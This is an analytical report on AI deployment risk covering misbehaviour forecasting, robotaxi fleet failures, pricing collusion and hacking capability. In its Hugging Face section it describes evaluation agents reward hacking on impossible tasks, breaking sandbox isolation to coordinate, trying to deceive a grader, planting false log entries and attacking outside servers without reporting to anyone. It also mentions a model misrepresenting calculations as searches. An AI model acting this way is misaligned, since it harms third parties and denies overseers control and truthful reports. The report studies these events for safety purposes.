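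OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. OpenAI fixed the final predictions after the model's release but before looking at the results. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

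Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But it was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about large changes like these, although they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation on real user conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error from the change in queries would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in queries therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least for fairly common failures in successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the method would still work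 after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

Replaying conversations can't replace extreme-value forecasting, because it mostly detects failures that appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues, citing work by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues, suggest how future versions might estimate rarer failures. This approach would combine realistic queries with a method for extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in them.

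Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This would help with gradual changes, but a single catastrophic failure could still come before the next update. Every forecast also depends on someone choosing the right behaviour to measure, which OpenAI had failed to do with sycophancy.

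### Long tasks give few trials

A developer can ask a chatbot millions of separate questions, but the hundreds of actions an agent may take in one task aren't separate trials, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If each involved 300 actions, the agent would have taken about 16 million. But if a failure never appeared, the rule of three, applied to tasks rather than actions, would rule out only rates above about one in 18,000 tasks. Even that assumes the tasks are independent, which they aren't when agents communicate or share files.

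Agents are also hard to test realistically, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the second model could consult the original code and records of past tool use, a third model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without that access, the third model chose the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time.

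In the 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later added a note to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to the card, Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues' graders read written reasoning to detect misalignment. If the graders in the Astra simulation did the same, some of the fall in flags could be because they missed more misbehaviour.

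## Robotaxi fleets: safer per mile, failing together

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are AI agents that already carry out long tasks on public streets. American regulators require operators to report crashes, so researchers can measure the effects of robotaxis better than those of most AI systems. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading American operator. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver.

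### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark starts from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive in each county. Waymo leaves out freeways and, because crashes are more common in dense areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. The totals in its first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The 95 per cent intervals come from a simple calculation on the counts that treats the benchmark as exact.

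| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
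| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but the choice of benchmark affects their size. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 per cent fewer than drivers overall.

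Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not adjust for the time of day. The company also leaves a crash out of the serious category until it obtains a police report, so the latest count of serious crashes could rise. Its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Still, anyone can check the calculations against federal crash reports, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

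### Did growth make the cars safer?

A larger fleet meets rare situations more often. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would come up about twice a year for a fleet driving 400,000 miles a week, and about 20 times a year at 4 million. Waymo had passed the higher weekly rate by the time it had driven around 170 million miles in total. Engineers can study each case and send a correction to every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss teaches nobody else. Federal reporting rules add pressure to make these corrections, because regulators see the crashes too.

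There is only limited published evidence that this made the driving safer. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million, and it was unchanged at 271 million. For this cumulative figure to hold steady while mileage grew by 60 per cent, the newer miles must have been about as safe as the older ones, relative to human driving.

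The reduction in serious crashes improved from 92 to 95 per cent, but this could be due to chance. Three serious crashes in the first 170 million miles and none in the next 101 million would produce exactly these figures. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a 17 per cent chance of no serious crashes in those 101 million miles.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The falling rate is better evidence of improvement, but it does not isolate the effect of scale, because Waymo changed its software and moved into new cities during the same period, and no comparable fleet stayed small. The record does show that a developer can multiply deployment many times over without making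 each mile more dangerous.

### One update, every car

Fleet-wide updates can spread a fault as quickly as a correction. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while children might be crossing.

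*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that all 3,067 of the company's cars had the defect. Monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. Waymo corrected every car between 5 and 17 November, three weeks before it filed the recall. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. Owners of conventional cars would have had to take them to a garage for the repair.

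Most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the quick correction, so NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether it had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant further improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo had a similar problem with closed freeway lanes. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. One reason was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software and later returned to them. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports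 eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where the cars could go, but three more entered a closed lane three days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. None of the October and November cases caused a collision, so a count of crashes leaves them out. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways.

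A correction can also leave a related problem unsolved. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May after one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. In November, Waymo suspended service in San Francisco after its cars stopped at flooded streets and blocked traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. They were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but could request confirmation from a remote human assistant when uncertain. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but made so many requests for confirmation that a backlog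 formed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still in intersections.

The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 Waymo cars during the city's December power outage. The count covers stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, The Voice says. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff phoned Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes.

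Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute, so 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If 800 cars each ask once every 20 minutes, they make 40 requests a minute and few cars wait. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can keep only 350 cars moving, and the other 450 are stuck. A fleet of 300 cars making requests just as often would not have this backlog.

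Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. Asking for help is sensible for one car but can be dangerous when hundreds do it at once. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing the jams might require moving particular cars first. He thinks this may be hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

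Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had a similar failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of its robotaxis stopped in the road, and local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police cited only a system failure. A column in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule requiring each car to stop where it was. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope on their own when they lose contact with remote help.

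### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose a city has 3,000 robotaxis, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, about three stall on an average day, and more than ten stall on fewer than one day in 3,000. If a single shared cause stalls them all at once, the average is still three a day, but on 999 days out of 1,000 no car stalls, and on the remaining day all 3,000 do.

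Stalled cars do more harm when they fail together, because a city can clear only so many at once. A towing service that can clear 50 cars an hour would remove three in a few minutes but take 60 hours to remove 3,000, with ambulances stuck behind them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake.

Waymo's safety record cannot rule out this kind of failure, because ordinary miles provide plenty of evidence about independent crashes but very little about city-wide emergencies. The 271 million miles may include only one power cut as large as San Francisco's. Correlated failure therefore weakens the usual argument that a long safe record makes a system predictable, but it does not cancel the benefit of avoiding several hundred injury crashes.

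### The argument for gradual deployment

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI gradually is safer than developing it in private and releasing it all at once. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that gradual release gives people and governments time to understand, adapt to and regulate the technology, and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. He added that the balance of benefits and risks could shift as systems become more powerful, in which case OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment.

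Delay can also cause harm when the existing alternative is dangerous. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument for early release is stronger for robotaxis than for products with no comparable death toll to reduce. It also fits Gans's point that some harms are discovered only through use.

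For developers to learn safely this way, harms must be visible, bounded and reversible. The robotaxi cases meet these conditions unevenly:

- **Visible.** A car that passes a school bus leaves witnesses and often video. One Texas school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed its buses. ChatGPT's flattery, by contrast, looked like success in OpenAI's tests.
- **Bounded.** A single faulty car can hurt only people near it. A stalled fleet can delay emergency services across a city, although a company can limit this by capping the number of cars it runs in one place.
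- **Reversible.** Waymo owns its cars, so it can park them or replace their software within days. That helps only before anyone dies, and developers of open-weight models have no such option.

The power cut suggests that early trials must also produce the same kinds of harm as later ones. In the example with 70 assistants, a trial with 300 cars would have gone smoothly, with no sign of the jam that occurs at 800. Growing slowly would not necessarily have helped, because the jam occurs only when a large fleet and a large power cut coincide. A developer would have to create those conditions deliberately, for instance by simulating 800 requests at once or by sending some assistants home during an exercise.

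### Would more developers help?

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop risk losing everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study a similar problem in software, where many organisations rely on the same algorithm. They show that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unexpected happens.

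In their example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. A human assessor ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time, and second or third a quarter of the time each. An algorithm ranks that person first 60 per cent of the time, and second or third 20 per cent each. Each firm does better on average with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they hire the outstanding applicant only when the shared ranking puts that person in the top two, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Two independent human assessors would succeed 81 per cent of the time, because the second has a fresh chance to correct the first one's mistake.

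The loss in this example is small, but the incentive could matter a great deal for correlated failure. Every customer has a good reason to choose the best available system, but none bears all the risk created when the whole city depends on it.

Having several developers could reduce that dependence. If three companies ran 1,000 cars each and their failures were independent, the average would still be three stalled cars a day. One of the three fleets would stall entirely about once every 333 days, three times as often as before, but all 3,000 cars would stall together only once in a billion days. A city that can cope with 1,000 stalled cars but not 3,000 would be much safer.

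Different companies' fleets may not fail independently, because they may use the same mobile network, cloud provider or chips, and a power cut darkens the traffic lights for all of them. If a shared cause accounted for a fifth of each car's 0.1 per cent daily risk of stalling, all 3,000 cars would stall together once every 5,000 days on average, however many companies ran them. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected by the San Francisco power cut (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). But Tesla's cars there had people in the driver's seat, so comparing them with Waymo's is a poor test of whether Tesla's software would have coped on its own.

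Regulation can also spread disruption between companies that share no software. China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan failure, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). A passenger could therefore lose access to one company's cars because of another's fault.

Splitting the market among several companies also leaves each with less driving experience. If five companies shared Waymo's mileage equally, each would have about 54 million miles and, unless they exchanged data, a fifth as many rare situations to learn from. If newcomers crashed more per mile, the extra everyday injuries could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a rare city-wide stoppage. Regulators could get some of that benefit without new developers by requiring a single company to run different software versions in different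 cars or to update its fleet in stages.

For language models, the number of developers is an even poorer guide to how independently systems fail. If a hundred companies fine-tune the same open-weight model or distil the same teacher model, their products are likely to inherit many of the same faults and may fail on the same unusual request.

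## Many agents at once: the Hugging Face incident

Copies of one model share its faults. If they can also exchange messages, they can pass on discoveries and draw one another into new activities. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

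Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

### A test with impossible tasks

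OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

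Some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym puts the share at 30 to 40 per cent. Of all the tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed as instructed looked for other ways to score, which is called reward hacking.

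Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but all the sandboxes drew software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, and other agents found it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent of them took part.

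### From cheating to an attack

Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Other agents recruited those with little budget left, urging them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information.

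The agents targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold clues about the grading. They obtained working logins on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers the next day. METR identified 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

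METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to copy. The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. However, an AI model classified the reasons, and METR did not have time to check its work closely. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

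Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

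A human conspiracy becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each of 700 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than one in 1,000. Seven hundred agents running on two models from the same company offer much less protection, because their failures to report are also correlated. If one agent does not report, that is strong evidence that its copies won't either.

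### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
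| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up new message boards and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and linked the agents to Hugging Face |

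Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests, told the public on 21 July and later shut down the research model.

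Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. They regained control of the software store using material that the earlier agents had left in it. Agents can therefore build on the work of agents that have stopped running, so shutting down one group does not fully remove the danger.

### Numbers and ability

The number of agents and the ability of each one contributed to the attack in different ways. Suppose a break-in requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. A single agent has a one in a million chance of making both. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes both is 0.12 per cent. If they share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance of a break-in rises to 49 per cent.

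Now suppose each agent is ten times as likely to make each discovery. The chance of a break-in rises to 11 per cent if 1,200 agents work separately and to almost 100 per cent if they share their discoveries. But if one of the discoveries were too hard for every agent, no number of agents could break in.

METR found that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest examples are experiments that put an agent's own task at risk. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn from the result itself, but in a group it can arrange for others to receive it. The agent that started the main message board also passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent became the main coordinator.

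Other evidence points to the ability of individual agents. OpenAI attributes the main series of break-ins at Hugging Face to one instance of the research model, while METR traces the main steps to at least two agents. If OpenAI is right, a single agent might have carried out much of the attack alone. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

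Training also mattered. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes communicated through improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Over one training run, such messages did not become much more common, but the serious cases rose sharply. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A group of the same size and ability might have behaved differently with other training, instructions or software.

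Neither report compares these agents with an otherwise identical group that could not communicate, or with a group a tenth of the size. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of the attack was due to the number of agents. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July the agents still had no general way past the grader they had imagined. They also got in one another's way. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

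The evidence has other weaknesses. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records, although Sol was one of the two models involved and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries that agents had inserted, though the entries METR found were small tests. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the questions it agreed with METR did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

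OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls it a "major warning shot". The combination kept recurring at OpenAI, though it may be rare elsewhere. Agents had improvised message boards in May and June, and on 8 July they started two within about five hours, with the second set up by an agent that did not know about the first.

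### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The Hugging Face incident has no comparison group, but economists have measured a simpler kind of interaction between AI systems by comparing markets that had one system with markets that had several. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Such software sets prices using data on sales, costs and competitors' prices, and learns from the resulting profit.

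No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

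Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just when its profits were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may help pay for new technology. This method works only if headquarters' decisions don't otherwise affect a station's margin, which is the pump price of fuel minus what the station pays for it.

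Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report the main estimates in a summary. Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent overall, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had adopted. An earlier version of the paper, from Assad and colleagues (2020), reports that in two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations adopted.

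The harm to each customer is small. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent rise in that margin would add about €1.60 to the price of 50 litres. But every driver in the area would pay it, including those who had never heard of the software.

Faster responses to price cuts could explain why both stations must adopt the software. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents, sells another 500 litres a day and earns €120. If its competitor takes a week to match the cut, the first station earns an extra €140 before both stations' earnings fall to €80 a day. If the competitor's software matches the cut within an hour, the first station gains less than a euro, so it has no reason to cut its price. When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower competitor.

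The data fit this explanation. Where every station had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This doesn't prove that the software had learned to collude, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. But if the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

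### Why the harm can grow faster than use

An effect that needs two adopters is rare at first and then grows quickly. If a share *a* of stations adopts, and each decides independently, both stations adopt in a share *a*² of two-station markets. The table below assumes that margins rise by 40 per cent in markets where both adopt and stay the same in the others.

| Stations that adopt | Two-station markets where both adopt | Average rise in margins across two-station markets |
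|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

Each time adoption doubles, the harm quadruples, or grows eightfold in three-station markets where all three must adopt. If the software also saves each station a fixed amount of work, that benefit only doubles. Harm therefore rises relative to benefit as use spreads, as the staged-risk claim requires. More use of independent systems would not have this effect.

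A small trial would probably miss this harm. If a supplier gave its software to a random 5 per cent of stations, 95 per cent of the trial stations in two-station markets would face a competitor without it, and their margins would not rise. The A/B tests that Meta and Cursor use could miss similar harms because they would not show what happens when everyone has the new model.

In practice, the share of two-station markets where both stations adopt is not exactly the square of the adoption rate, because stations don't decide independently. If neighbouring stations always adopted together, 20 per cent adoption would affect 20 per cent of these markets instead of 4 per cent, and the harm would grow only in proportion to use. The harm would also show up earlier, when fewer customers were exposed.

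The square of the number of agents also overstates how much communication grew among OpenAI's agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,200 can form about 719,000, but an agent can read only so many messages. Six hours after the main message board started, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end, about 1,200 agents had posted roughly 63,000. The number of agents had grown 16-fold, so growth with the square would have meant about 250 times as many messages. There were only 32 times as many, even though the agents had several more days to write them. Message counts are a crude measure of influence, though, since a single post about a way into Hugging Face redirected hundreds of agents.

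### Can pricing algorithms learn to collude?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. OpenAI's agents colluded against a test while often miscoordinating with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarising Hammond et al., notes that markets are the standard setting for studying collusion. But petrol-station data contain only prices, so economists have used simulations to study what pricing algorithms can learn.

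Clark and Ershov cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and by Klein (2021) as evidence that reinforcement learning algorithms can learn to keep prices high. When a competitor undercuts them, the algorithms can learn to punish it by temporarily lowering their own prices. The threat of punishment then keeps prices up, although nobody programmed the algorithms to cooperate and they exchange no messages.

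Other economists dispute how far these results apply to real markets. Some combinations of algorithms make competition stronger, and work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes suggests the outcome may depend on how each algorithm learns. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that theorists did not agree on whether adopting such software leads to coordination. The German study supports the more worrying simulations, but it covers one product in one country, and the researchers could not see which software each station used.

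Whether more developers would help depends on that missing detail. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could raise competitors' prices by pooling their data or giving them the same pricing rule, in which case more suppliers might weaken the effect. But if separately designed algorithms learn on their own to keep prices high, adding suppliers would do little to lower them. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

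Regulators could also test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, as Clark and Ershov suggest. To catch an effect like the German one, regulators would have to give the software to every competitor in the simulated market. Even if they found such an effect, the law might not forbid it. Most competition laws target explicit agreements between companies, and a petrol station that buys pricing software on its own has not made one.

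## How hacking ability spread from one developer to many

OpenAI could shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but nobody can shut down an open-weight model once other people have copies. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, then the best AI model at hacking, to selected organisations. By about the end of August, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it on one difficult test. Defenders had the time between those dates, the open-weight lag, to prepare.

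### A restricted model and its rivals

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic wanted software companies, security researchers and governments to find and fix flaws before users of the next generation of models found them.

Breaking into software takes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a flaw, and exploit development, which is turning that flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about exploit development. Mythos Preview could build the parts of an attack and join them into a complete one, which was a main reason Anthropic did not release it generally.

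Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

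Among closed models, this hacking ability was rare for only a few weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks on company networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks, after Mythos Preview, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed one. However, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions.

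### Measuring the open-weight lag

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The 18 easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require an expert with over ten years' experience.

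GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking even when it was new.

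AISI estimated the lag from these results at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on the network attack must have been more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

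The lag in hacking is similar to the lag in general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

Public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is. According to an article by Gradient, Epoch AI has noted that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the published scores. CAISI saw something similar when it wrote its own software problems and tested GLM-5.2 on them. The model did much worse than Opus 4.6, although the two did equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks.

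### Two more months, two more models

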